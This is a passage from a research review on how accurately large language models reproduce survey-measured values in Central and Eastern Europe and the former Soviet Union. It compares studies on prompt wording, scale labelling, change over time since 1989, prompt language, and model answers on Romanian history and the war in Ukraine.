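Wang tested the explanation on 22 questions, with and without the country's name, and with and without words for the two ends of the scale. He set aside two of the reversed questions because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer, leaving ten reversed questions. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on the reversed ones. When words described the ends of the scale, naming the country improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed ones. The median correlation over all 22 questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. Llama showed the same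 pattern.

The model, the respondents and the questions stayed the same, so the few words added to explain the scale had removed errors that looked like ignorance of the countries. This matters especially for Central and Eastern Europe, because attitudes to homosexuality are among the largest differences between East and West. An analyst who supplied only numbers would find the worst errors on these questions and might blame Western training text or liberal raters. A claim that a model misunderstands conservative societies is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether the prompt explained what the numbers meant. Wang suspects that some published tests disagree because their prompts differ in this way.

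The models could still have a Western bias. A model can place Bulgarians below Swedes on acceptance of gay people and still put them much too close together. The experiment shows that the model got the order roughly right, but the errors in level and spread need a separate explanation.

### Religion and morality in larger models

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, the four larger models did best on religion. The study measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer a model came to a country's real answers when the prompt named the country than when it gave its default answer in English. On religious questions, GPT-5.4's forecasts were 0.38 closer on average, Qwen3-235B's 0.36 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.27. GPT-5.4 also got the broad order of countries right, with Arab countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Britain well below it.

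Trust in institutions was the clearest weakness, although it was the strongest subject in Wang's study. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India, missed China's unusually high trust, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. The choice of countries may explain the contrast with Wang's study. Within Europe, people in rich, well-governed countries mostly trust their institutions more, so a model can rank countries well from general knowledge of prosperity and corruption. China does not fit that pattern. The measures also explain part of the contrast, since only a distance measure penalises estimates for being too close to the middle.

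Russia was the only post-socialist country among the 13. The researchers made their requests in Russian, and the wording made a large difference for GPT-5.4. When they asked it how someone from Russia would answer, its answers were 0.081 closer to Russians' real answers than its default answers in English were. When they told it to answer as if it were from Russia, the gain was only 0.012. The corresponding gains were 0.032 and 0.006 for Qwen3-235B, and 0.023 and 0.018 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

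Wang detected no difference between role-play and forecasting requests with his small Qwen model. The larger models may contain information about Russians that role-play doesn't bring out, so a user who wants a description would do better to ask what most Russians think than to tell the model to be Russian. Across all 13 countries, forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from the real answers from 0.34 to 0.27, which is still a large gap. Some distance is unavoidable when a single answer stands for a divided population.

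An older and broader study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), tested about 20 models on how acceptable people in a given country find behaviour such as divorce, abortion or taking bribes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.50 with WVS averages from 55 countries and at 0.62 with a 2013 Pew survey. Many openly available models had correlations near zero or negative, including large ones such as Llama 2 70B (−0.33 and −0.60). On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error across models was about 0.6 for homosexuality and abortion, compared with 0.39 for divorce.

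These correlations are limited evidence of how well models capture differences between countries, because they combine all countries and topics, and people nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. A model that reproduces this pattern can reach a respectable correlation without any information about Poland or Georgia. Mohammadi and colleagues also recorded refusals and "don't know" as 0 on the WVS scale, which starts at 1. If these zeros went into the country averages, they made people look more disapproving than they are, especially on sensitive topics that many respondents avoid. The errors by topic are averages over many weak models, so they are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would get wrong.

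### The missing evidence on the state and the market

Attitudes to state ownership and redistribution are central to any account of post-socialist societies, but researchers have tested models on them much less than on religion or trust. The first studies left them out for a technical reason. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested models that fill in a missing word, by turning survey questions into sentences with a gap and comparing the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" in that gap.

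WVS questions on the economy ask people to place themselves between two opposing statements, for instance that incomes should be more equal or that individual effort needs greater incentives. Arora and colleagues had models fill in a missing word, which can't capture that choice, so they dropped the whole section on economic values. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) reused the same sentences with a newer type of model in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, so their study also left out economic values. Both studies included Romanian and Serbian, but they used the language of the prompt as a stand-in for the country instead of naming it. Even with the economic questions, they would have tested only indirectly what models say about Romanians or Serbs.

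Chat models can answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so that format no longer keeps economic questions out of tests. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) includes the WVS questions on income equality and on private or government ownership of business. *SimBench* (2025) draws on an international survey that asks who should be most responsible for reducing income differences, and *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compares ChatGPT with ESS respondents on inequality and the size of government. But scores for individual post-socialist countries are scarce.

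The newest figures for named countries come from *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. It combined six questions, including those on income equality, ownership and the state's responsibility for people's welfare, into a measure of support for state intervention. When forecasting for a named country, GPT-5.4 came 0.165 closer to the real answers than it did by default. Gemini 2.5 Flash came 0.067 closer and Qwen3-235B 0.053 closer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.037 further away. These figures are averages over all 13 countries, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 improved for Russia. Its improvement could come almost entirely from countries such as India or Egypt.

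Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, focused on economic views and living standards, including ownership, competition and redistribution. They gave six models profiles of people from Britain, the United States, Argentina and China, none of which is in Central or Eastern Europe. In 94 per cent of the comparisons, the difference between a model's average and the human average was statistically significant. Large samples can make even a trivial difference significant, so their second test is more informative. The average answer of two randomly chosen people was closer to the true average than the simulated data 61 per cent of the time, and that of 16 people was closer more than 86 per cent of the time.

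Abels and colleagues included the questions on ownership and competition, as well as a post-socialist country, Moldova, but their main comparisons average the errors over all topics. Only one of Wang's 42 questions is about economic policy. It asks whether the government should reduce differences in income, and it uses the same scale as the questions on gay rights, with 1 for strong agreement. If the prompt gives only the numbers, a model could reverse the scale here too.

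The WVS economic questions pose a similar problem because the pro-market end of the scale is 10 for income equality but 1 for ownership. A model that associates high numbers with one political side would answer one of the two questions backwards, and averaging them could hide the mistake.

Questions about ownership would be a particularly good test because the survey results contradict a common assumption about the legacy of communism. In the EBRD's analysis, people in post-communist countries were less likely to favour public ownership than people in other emerging economies. A model that relied on the assumption would probably show the opposite. The test would need separate results for several countries, and it would need to describe both ends of each scale in words.

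### An average of the neighbours

To compare the correlation of 0.44 with what a simpler method would achieve, Wang estimated each country's average as the mean of the other surveyed countries in its region, without using a language model. This method's median correlation was 0.55. The best comparison for ranking is the prompt with only a country name, which reached 0.52, so the two methods rank countries about equally well.

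The neighbour average estimated levels much more accurately than the model with full profiles. Its typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. On a question that runs from 0 to 10, that is a little over half a point for the neighbour average and 1.8 points for the model. The neighbour average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Adding national income to the neighbour calculation raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the error slightly, to 0.052.

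This is a strong argument against using such models to fill in a country that a survey missed. A researcher who lacks data for Romania in ESS Round 11 already has data for Bulgaria, Serbia and Hungary, and should start with those. The result is weaker evidence about what a model has learned, because the neighbour average uses real answers from the same survey round, while the model produced its numbers without access to any of them.

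The average of a country's neighbours can also be a poor estimate, especially in a region as varied as this one. Pew's figures for belief in God are 86 per cent in Poland, 59 in Hungary and 60 in Germany. Their average is 68 per cent, but the figure for Czechia is 29. A model that has learned only that Czechs are unusually secular could easily do better. The advantage of the neighbour average may therefore depend on the topic. Wang's battery contains only one question about religion, on how often people attend services.

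No survey could check either a model's answers about Turkmenistan or an estimate made by averaging the Central Asian countries in the World Values Survey (WVS), but readers could at least see the assumptions behind the average.

### Survey knowledge or national stereotype

A model could rank countries correctly on trust in the police because it has learned survey results, or because it has learned what people commonly write about those countries. Wang points out that his experiments cannot separate these explanations, since a country's name would move answers in the right direction in either case. He says the name triggers a "country-level assumption" that personal details do not change.

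Several of his results suggest that the model relied more on countries' reputations than on knowledge of survey data. It put countries in a plausible order but got the distances between them wrong, and useful information about income made its rankings worse. It also did best on subjects that journalists and academics often discuss, such as trust in parliament, and worse on private matters such as health or feeling safe at night. This contrast is weak evidence, because the questions on health and safety were also among those with a reversed scale. The differences between countries may also have been small because the model tends to give cautious answers near the middle of the scale, which would compress the differences even if it had memorised every survey table.

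People make a similar mistake. Wang cites a study of 49 cultures by Terracciano and colleagues (2005), in which people largely agreed about the character of different nations, but their views did not match the personality traits that members of those nations reported. He also cites Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), who found that models given a nationality rated western European countries more favourably than eastern European ones. Such a general preference could produce a correct ranking on trust in the police while making an eastern country look worse on questions where it does well.

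The larger models also seem to rely on broad contrasts between countries. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, naming the country made answers much more accurate for Jordan, Egypt and India but barely improved them for Britain, Canada and the United States. One reason is that the default answers already fit the latter three better. But Qwen3-235B's forecasts for all three were further from the real answers than its default answers were, so it made changes and got many of them wrong. If the same holds within Central and Eastern Europe, a model might easily distinguish Russia from Sweden but not Latvia from Lithuania.

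Countries whose survey answers contradict their reputation are the best test of whether a model has learned the survey results or relies on reputation. Belarusians are much more likely than Russians to say that most people can be trusted, and Croats are much more likely than the far less religious Czechs to say they would accept a Muslim into their family. A model that relies on reputation would probably give Belarusians and Russians similar levels of trust and rate Czechs as more tolerant than Croats.

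A country's reputation is enough to tell whether Finns trust their police more than Bulgarians trust theirs. It is a worse guide where opinion has changed quickly, as it did on abortion in Poland after 2020, because much of the text about a country describes how its people used to think.

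## How well models follow changes in values since 1989

Values in the post-socialist countries have moved in different directions since 1989, so a model can't infer a country's past values from the general rule that societies become more secular and tolerant as they grow richer. Researchers have recently tested whether models reproduce the changes recorded in surveys, but the tests include few of these countries, and the most detailed one covers only the years after the upheaval of the early 1990s.

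### How people's answers changed

Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, compared 65 societies across three waves of the World Values Survey. Economic development generally went with more tolerant and trusting values, but several Soviet successor states shifted towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Inglehart's theory allows for this because it links self-expression values to growing up in increasing security, and life in these countries was becoming less secure. But upbringing alone can't explain why adults changed their answers within a few years.

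The change was especially large in Russia. *Russia's "Impressionable Years" and Putin's Inheritance* (2023) uses combined WVS and EVS data to show that between 1990 and 1995 Russians came to give democratic freedoms a lower priority and to want more state intervention in the economy. Alexeev, Pyle and Wang argue that economic hardship hurt support for liberal values more in Russia because Russians, unlike people elsewhere in post-communist Europe, did not experience the end of communism as a national liberation. The gap that opened in those years has lasted. A model that attributes Russians' views of the state entirely to the Soviet period would miss the changes of the early 1990s.

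Belarus shows that a country can stay in place on the cultural map while opinion changes on markets, which none of the map's ten items covers. According to BEROC, a Belarusian economic research centre, Belarusians have not shifted fundamentally towards secular or self-expression values since the 1990s. But their economic views changed noticeably, and by 2020 Belarus ranked 15th of 76 countries on an index of how far people prefer the free market to the state.

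Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used WVS data to trace the paths of 40 countries across the map since about 2000. They measured each path's straightness by dividing the distance between its start and end by the total distance travelled. Scores range from 0 for a path that returns to its start to 1 for a straight path. They called a path directional if its straightness was clearly above 0.7, and a reversal if it was clearly below 0.5 and further checks confirmed the turn. They counted countries that moved less than 0.13 map units per decade as stable.

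| Country | WVS data used | Path | Average error of four models in placing the country today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan | Waves 4, 6 and 7 | Directional | 0.102 |
| Romania | 2005, 2012, 2018 | Directional | Between 0.11 and 0.30 |
| Serbia | 2001, 2006, 2017 | Directional | Between 0.11 and 0.30 |
| Russia | 2006, 2011, 2017 | Stable | 0.104 |
| Ukraine | 2006, 2011, 2020 | Unclear | Between 0.11 and 0.30 |

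Nearly all 40 countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values, so Romania, Serbia and Kyrgyzstan probably did too. Serbia was labelled as changing and Russia as stable, although they moved at similar rates of 0.146 and 0.119 units per decade. Both would have counted as stable if the researchers had set the threshold at 0.16, and neither would have at 0.10.

Only these five of the 29 post-socialist states are in the sample. Daryani and colleagues required at least three WVS surveys since 1999, including one in the latest wave, and did not use the EVS. These criteria exclude Poland, Hungary, Czechia, Bulgaria and the Baltic states, among others. Germany is included as a directional case, but without separate figures for the former East.

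The Ukrainian data stop in 2020. Wartime surveys found high trust in the army and in acquaintances, but this doesn't show where Ukraine now lies on the map, because the map's trust item is about "most people" and its other items cover quite different subjects. Comparing rounds of the European Social Survey cannot by itself separate the effects of the war from earlier changes, because the survey was not conducted in Ukraine for about a decade before Round 11.

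### How accurately models place countries today

Daryani and colleagues tested one model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. For each of the map's ten items, they asked the model what share of a population would choose each answer. Some prompts named no country, some named only a country, and some named a country and a survey year. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the results. Their prompts explained in words what the numbers on each scale meant, which avoided the reversed scales that had spoiled some of Wang's results.

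They then applied the same formula to the models' answers and the survey answers, standardising each item and taking a simple average of the items on each axis. The resulting units are much smaller than those of the published map, so the distances cannot be compared with those Tao and colleagues reported for older models. Most countries lie within 0.70 units of zero on each axis, and the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

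When the prompt named the country, the models' average distance from that country's latest surveyed position was 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. When the prompt named no country, the distances were between 0.49 and 0.62. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference.

Russia and Kyrgyzstan were among the four countries that the models placed most accurately, with average errors of about 0.10, compared with 0.40 for Thailand, the worst case. Gemini was 0.036 from Russia's surveyed position, and Claude was 0.037 from Kyrgyzstan's. The Kyrgyz result is surprising if accuracy depends mainly on how much people write online in a country's own language. Foreign commentary or text in Russian may have made up for a shortage of Kyrgyz text, or errors on individual items may have cancelled out in the averages. Four of the five worst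 results were for East and South-East Asian countries, most of which have plenty of text online.

These models also separated countries better than the small models Wang tested, which made countries look far too alike. Gemini and GPT spread the countries about as widely as the surveys did. Claude's spread was 65 per cent of the surveys' on the traditional–secular axis, and Qwen's was 77 per cent on the survival/self-expression axis. Some of the improvement may come from asking models for a whole population's answers instead of simulating one person at a time.

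Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression on average, Qwen by 0.118 units, GPT by 0.085 and Claude by 0.043. Gemini had no such bias. On the traditional-secular axis, Qwen made countries too secular and the other three made them slightly too traditional. These are averages over 40 countries, so they don't show whether the models also placed Romania or Serbia too far towards self-expression. If they did, they understated the concern with survival that sets many post-socialist societies apart from equally secular western ones.

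### Which years the answers resemble

Daryani and colleagues tested what period a model describes when the prompt gives no year. For each country, they found the survey wave closest to the model's answer, leaving out the four stable countries, including Russia. On average, the closest wave was older than the latest one by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. The latest Romanian data are from 2018, so a model with a six-year lag would describe Romania as it was in about 2012.

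The lags are less precise than they look. A model's answers cannot match a survey later than the latest wave, so errors can only make them look older. Choosing one of each country's waves at random would give an average lag of about eight years, which is hard to distinguish from Claude's seven, and would pick the latest wave for about 30 per cent of countries. Claude was closest to the latest wave for 36 per cent of countries, GPT for 42, Gemini for 56 and Qwen for 58. Gemini's and Qwen's answers therefore clearly favour recent data, while Claude's hardly favour any period. Averaged over all the countries, each model was still closest to the latest wave, although Claude was almost as close to the wave before (0.180 for the latest, 0.184 for the one before).

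In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) found much the same with individual questions and six mostly different models. When their prompts named a country but no year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, where two surveys were available, the newer one was the better match 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from picking a year at random.

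Liu, Kaneko and Chu reached a more favourable conclusion in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared models' answers with the fifth, sixth and seventh WVS waves on 75 shared questions and found the closest match with the seventh. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during alignment training hold present-day views, and because recent opinions are easier to find online.

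Their choice of countries weakens this result. They kept a country only if a model matched its seventh-wave answers about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. Countries chosen this way will tend to fit the seventh wave best. Apart from Germany as a whole, no post-socialist country qualified for any of the five models. Slovakia was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched best, but it did not qualify because the average of all countries matched its answers better than the model did.

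The result could also have a simpler explanation. Most of the countries that passed are rich and liberal, including the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand. If opinion there has moved towards the liberal answers that models tend to give by default, the match would improve with every survey wave even if a model had learned nothing about dates. In a country where opinion moved the other way, as in Russia in the early 1990s, the same default answers would fit the older survey better.

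### How much of the movement models reproduce

When the prompts named both the country and the year, the models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the model's direction was less than 90 degrees from the real one for 83 to 92 per cent of the countries that had moved, and less than 45 degrees from it for 50 to 69 per cent. A model could achieve much of this agreement by making every country more secular and liberal over time.

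The models understated how far values moved in the ten countries with clear directional paths. The typical model movement was 45 per cent of the real one for Claude, 56 for Gemini, 58 for GPT and 68 for Qwen. A country that actually moved 0.20 units would move between about 0.09 and 0.14 in the models' answers. Romania, Serbia and Kyrgyzstan are among the ten, so the finding applies to the region more directly than most of the study's averages, but it doesn't show how far any model moved Romania in particular.

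The models also overstated change in the four countries whose values had barely shifted. The median shift in these countries was 0.097 units in the surveys, but ranged from 0.113 for Gemini to 0.170 for GPT in the models' answers. Four countries are too few to establish a general tendency, and the median doesn't show whether the models exaggerated the change in Russia.

A harder test is whether a model places changes in a country's values at the right time. The researchers compared the change between each survey and the next with the model's change for the same years, then shuffled the model's changes and compared again. If a model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse. Shuffling clearly worsened the match for Gemini, and only just did for Claude. For GPT and Qwen, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

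Each of the five post-socialist countries had only three surveys, so there were only two steps to swap. Results were stronger among the 14 countries with four surveys, where GPT also passed, but none of those countries is post-socialist. Qwen did not reproduce the timing of changes in either group, although it came closest to the real distances on the directional paths. It may only be applying the general trend more strongly than the other models do.

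The models did worst when a country changed course. Six countries had confirmed reversals: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The researchers counted a model as reproducing a reversal if it showed the country turning sharply at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country met both conditions. The models may therefore describe the former Soviet Union poorly, because its best-known change after 1989 was a turn away from the general trend. But the study's data begin in 1999, so nobody has tested these models on that turn itself.

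### Politics and the economy

*ChronoCulture* covers more countries and subjects, including economic questions that are missing from the map. Saha and colleagues combined WVS data from 1995 to 2022 with data from the International Social Survey Programme, a series of national surveys that repeats topics about once a decade. They assembled 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated the response distribution for both years.

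The researchers measured distances between distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey. To separate errors about change from errors about the country in general, they excluded the quarter of country–question combinations on which a model's undated answer fitted the surveys worst. GPT-5.4 was accurate for both years in 80 per cent of cases where opinion had hardly changed, but in fewer than 20 per cent of cases with the largest changes.

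In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, the models were accurate for both years in an average of 28 per cent of WVS cases with large changes, compared with 35 per cent in western countries and 16 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. The regions differed less in the other survey programme. The models therefore do not perform exceptionally badly on post-socialist countries, but the regional average could hide a large difference between, for example, Romania and Kazakhstan.

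Accuracy depended more on the subject than on the region. Where opinion had changed a lot, the models were accurate for both years in 40 per cent of cases on family life, compared with 22 per cent on the role of government, 20 per cent on social inequality and 17 per cent on democracy and political engagement. On democracy, inequality and work, their estimates moved in the right direction only about half the time, and in 34 to 51 per cent of cases were identical for both years. Where opinion on democracy was stable, the models were accurate for both years in 71 per cent of cases. A test on a single recent survey could therefore make a model look dependable on a subject where it captures change poorly.

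Russian support for democracy and markets fell between 1990 and 1995, a change that Alexeev and colleagues consider central to Russia's later politics. A model that gives nearly the same answer for both years would leave out this change and make it harder for users to tell whether a present-day attitude comes from communism or from the transition.

Where opinion had changed most, naming the earlier year in the question brought all six models' estimates closer to the earlier survey, by about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. Naming the later year hardly helped. Where opinion had changed little or moderately, naming a year made the estimates slightly worse on average, and they often showed a change that had not happened. It therefore makes sense to give the date when asking what Russians thought in 1995, but adding "in 2026" to a question about Russians today is unlikely to make the answer more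 current.

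## The language of the prompt and models built in the region

When researchers have changed the language of a prompt, the model's answers have changed too, but they have seldom moved closer to the values of the people who speak that language. It was plausible that prompting in a local language such as Polish or Bulgarian would help. Nearly all Bulgarian text comes from Bulgarians, so a model that has learned to continue such text might pick up their opinions along with their grammar.

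### Asking in the local language

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) tested ten models on 63 survey items in eleven languages. Thirty-nine items came from the WVS and 24 from a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures. Native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, so today's leading systems may behave differently. Russia was the only fully post-socialist country in the study, which also covered Germany without separating East from West.

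The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. The first was in the local language and told the model to reply as a human. The second was also in the local language but told it to reply as a person of a given nationality, such as a Russian person. The third also named the nationality, but was in English. The researchers then correlated the models' average answers to 23 WVS questions with those of people in each country. A high correlation means that a model gives high scores to the same things people do.

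| Prompt | Correlation with Russians | With Germans | With Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Russian, as a human | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| In Russian, as a Russian | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| In English, as a Russian | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

When the models answered in Russian as a human, their answers resembled those of Germans far more than those of Russians. Prompts in Hindi (0.41), Arabic (0.38) and Chinese (0.38) produced answers closer to Russian opinion than prompts in Russian did. Only German prompts did worse, by 0.01. Russian was also the only language in the study that matched its own country less well than the other languages did on average.

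Telling the models in English to answer as a Russian doubled the correlation with Russians' answers, but the models' answers still resembled those of Germans and Americans more. They were even closer to those of real Russians when the models answered in English as an Arab person (0.53) than as a Russian (0.46). Perhaps the instruction to answer as a Russian mostly makes the answers less Western, without adding much that is specifically Russian. Llama sometimes began its answers as a Russian with "Comrade", so its portrayal of Russians seems to be at least partly a Soviet cliché.

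Across all eleven countries, the average correlation with the intended population was 0.47 for prompts in the local language alone, 0.57 for prompts in the local language that also gave the nationality, and 0.55 for English prompts that gave the nationality. Translating the prompt therefore adds very little once it names the country. Translation lowered the correlation on a different test, which measured whether the models ordered the countries correctly on each WVS question. The average there was 0.44 for English prompts with a nationality, 0.38 for the same prompts in the local language, and 0.23 for the local language alone.

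Prompt language gave weak results even though the models responded to it. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that switching languages changed the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but most of that change had little to do with how the populations differ. With language as the only clue, the models still ordered countries fairly well on whether casual sex is justifiable (a correlation of 0.62) and on the importance of religion (0.55). On the importance of politics, the correlation was slightly negative. On homosexuality, the models gave high acceptance scores in nearly every language, and their answers varied between countries only about a sixth as much as people's did.

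GPT-4o gave a usable reply to almost every question in English, but to only 73 per cent in Russian. The wording of the official questionnaires also varies between languages. In the German WVS, for instance, the question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, which sounds worse than the English wording. A difference between a model's German and English answers may therefore come partly from the translation.

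Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein found that answers differed between languages, but not in line with the surveys. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova found only slight correlations with human answers. Durmus and colleagues tried Russian, Turkish and Chinese and saw no consistent improvement. Liu, Kaneko and Chu were somewhat more positive. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), they found that a matching language improved the fit, but only modestly compared with the advantage Western countries already had.

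#### Moral questions in the languages of 26 post-socialist countries

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) has the widest coverage of the region, with all 26 post-socialist states in the joint WVS and EVS file, but it tested only one small model, GPT-4o-mini. It used 13 questions that the WVS and EVS word identically. The questions are about how far things such as tax evasion, bribery, divorce, abortion and the death penalty can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers copied the questions from the surveys' own questionnaires and asked each one ten times in each language, without naming a country.

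Where a survey had used several languages, the model's answers in each language were weighted by that language's share of the interviews. Ukraine's score therefore gives 54 per cent of the weight to answers in Ukrainian and 46 per cent to answers in Russian, while Kazakhstan's gives 53 per cent to Kazakh and 47 per cent to Russian. Interviewers in Belarus used only Russian, so the method gives Belarus and Russia the same score. If Belarusians and Russians hold different values, that score must be wrong for at least one of the two countries. In much of the former Soviet Union, a model cannot reliably tell a user's nationality from their language, however much it has learned about each country.

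The model's answers varied between languages, but languages of the same family did not generally give similar results. Its answers matched survey responses best in English-speaking and western European countries. Vicario and colleagues show the scores of individual countries only on maps and charts, and they do not compare the model's answers in Bulgarian, say, with its answers to the same questions in English. The study therefore shows that a gap between western Europe and most other places remains when the model is prompted in the local language, but not whether using that language narrowed the gap.

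The model's errors varied by subject. On fare-dodging, tax evasion, bribery and false benefit claims, its answers were stricter than people's and condemned nearly everything in nearly every language. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages clustered around those of rich Western countries. The paper at one point describes the model as more restrictive than people elsewhere on these subjects, which is hard to reconcile with that result, since Westerners are more accepting. People almost everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers were more lenient and varied widely between languages.

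A Bulgarian asking about a bribe in Bulgarian and a Dane asking in Danish would thus both probably hear firm disapproval. On divorce or abortion, both would probably hear a view close to the Danish one.

### Does more text mean a better match?

The usual explanation for such results is that models have seen too little text in smaller languages. The main evidence comes from two models that are now outdated, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Kazemi and colleagues found both models more accurate in languages with a larger share of the world's websites, though the link was weaker for GPT-4o. Of the three languages they tested from the region, Russian accounted for 4.1 per cent of websites, Serbian for 0.2 per cent and Tajik for 0.001 per cent. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most, and Tajikistan was among the countries with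 the largest errors.

Every prompt also named the country, so this did not test language alone. The scoring may also have exaggerated how much more common errors were in languages with little text online. Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it missed the real average by at least half of that average. A model has to be four points off to be wrong on a question where people average 8, but only one point off where they average 2. On the WVS moral questions, low numbers mean disapproval, so the rule is strictest for conservative societies, and many of the languages with little text online belong to such societies. Moral questions were one of three subjects where errors were clearly more common in these languages, along with security and political culture.

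Russian is a problem for the explanation. It is one of the largest languages on the web, yet prompts in Russian produced a worse match with Russians than prompts in Hindi, which has about a hundredth as many websites. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn give another example. Of the languages they tested, Meta officially tuned its Llama model for German, English, Hindi and Portuguese, but the model's answers matched people in Japan and the Netherlands much better than people in India and Brazil.

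The content of the text may matter more than the amount. People who write online are rarely typical of their country, and in Tajikistan or Belarus they also have to consider who might be reading. Kazemi and colleagues point out that where the state censors the internet, even a model that had learned the online text perfectly could misjudge what people believe. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Yuu Jinnai that separated language from content. A model trained on English text that reflected Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms.

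Training on more Tajik text very probably helps a model understand questions in Tajik and write the language decently. The evidence that it also gives the model Tajik opinions is much weaker. If alignment training teaches a model one preferred answer on abortion, knowing a language better may only help it express that answer more fluently.

### Disputed history and the war in Ukraine

Language matters more when the question is about a disputed event. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. A professional medievalist helped them choose and word the statements. The models had to answer yes or no, then give a rating from 1 to 10, then write a short essay on whether the statement was accurate.

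For each statement, the researchers measured how closely the answers in each language matched the consensus across all models and languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers agreed almost completely that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Answers in Hungarian scored only 0.38 on whether Transylvania had a Romanian majority in 1918. Answers in Russian scored 0.31 on whether a Latin-speaking population stayed in Dacia after the Roman army left, a claim central to Romanian national history, and 0.15 on whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

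These gaps follow recognisable national disputes, at least in the Hungarian case, but the answers were also inconsistent within each language. When the researchers repeated the yes-or-no questions four times, the models gave the same answer every time in 75 per cent of cases in English and Hungarian, 78 per cent in Romanian and 81 per cent in Russian. Some models also said yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating. If a Romanian and a Hungarian get different answers about Transylvania, the cause may be the difference in language or just chance.

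In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a larger test on three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He wrote ten pairs of statements about Russia's war in Ukraine, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian claim, and had the models rate their agreement in 112 languages. In one pair, the main motive for the invasion is security in the pro-Russian statement and a wish to dominate Ukraine in the pro-Ukrainian one. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and negative numbers favour Ukraine.

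The balance was negative in every language, so even the answers in Russian were not pro-Russian. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Ukrainian and Russian are 25 points apart mainly because Ukrainian is far from the average for all countries (−47.9), while Russian is only about three points from it. After Ukraine, the countries whose official languages produced the most pro-Ukrainian answers were Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland.

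The differences between languages partly follow public opinion. In 35 countries that Pew surveyed in 2024, the balance correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed Russia favourably. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages gave more pro-Ukrainian answers had also sent more aid relative to the size of their economies (the balance correlated with aid at −0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime messages from both sides enter the training text of many languages. He did not trace any such text, but he cites research showing that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media can shift a model's answers.

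Some of the variation could arise because models handle some languages poorly. The weakest lean towards Ukraine, at −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The statements were machine-translated, and models have been trained on little Sango text. A model that can only partly interpret the statements might agree moderately with both sides, which would also bring the balance closer to zero. This is less likely to explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models handle both languages well.

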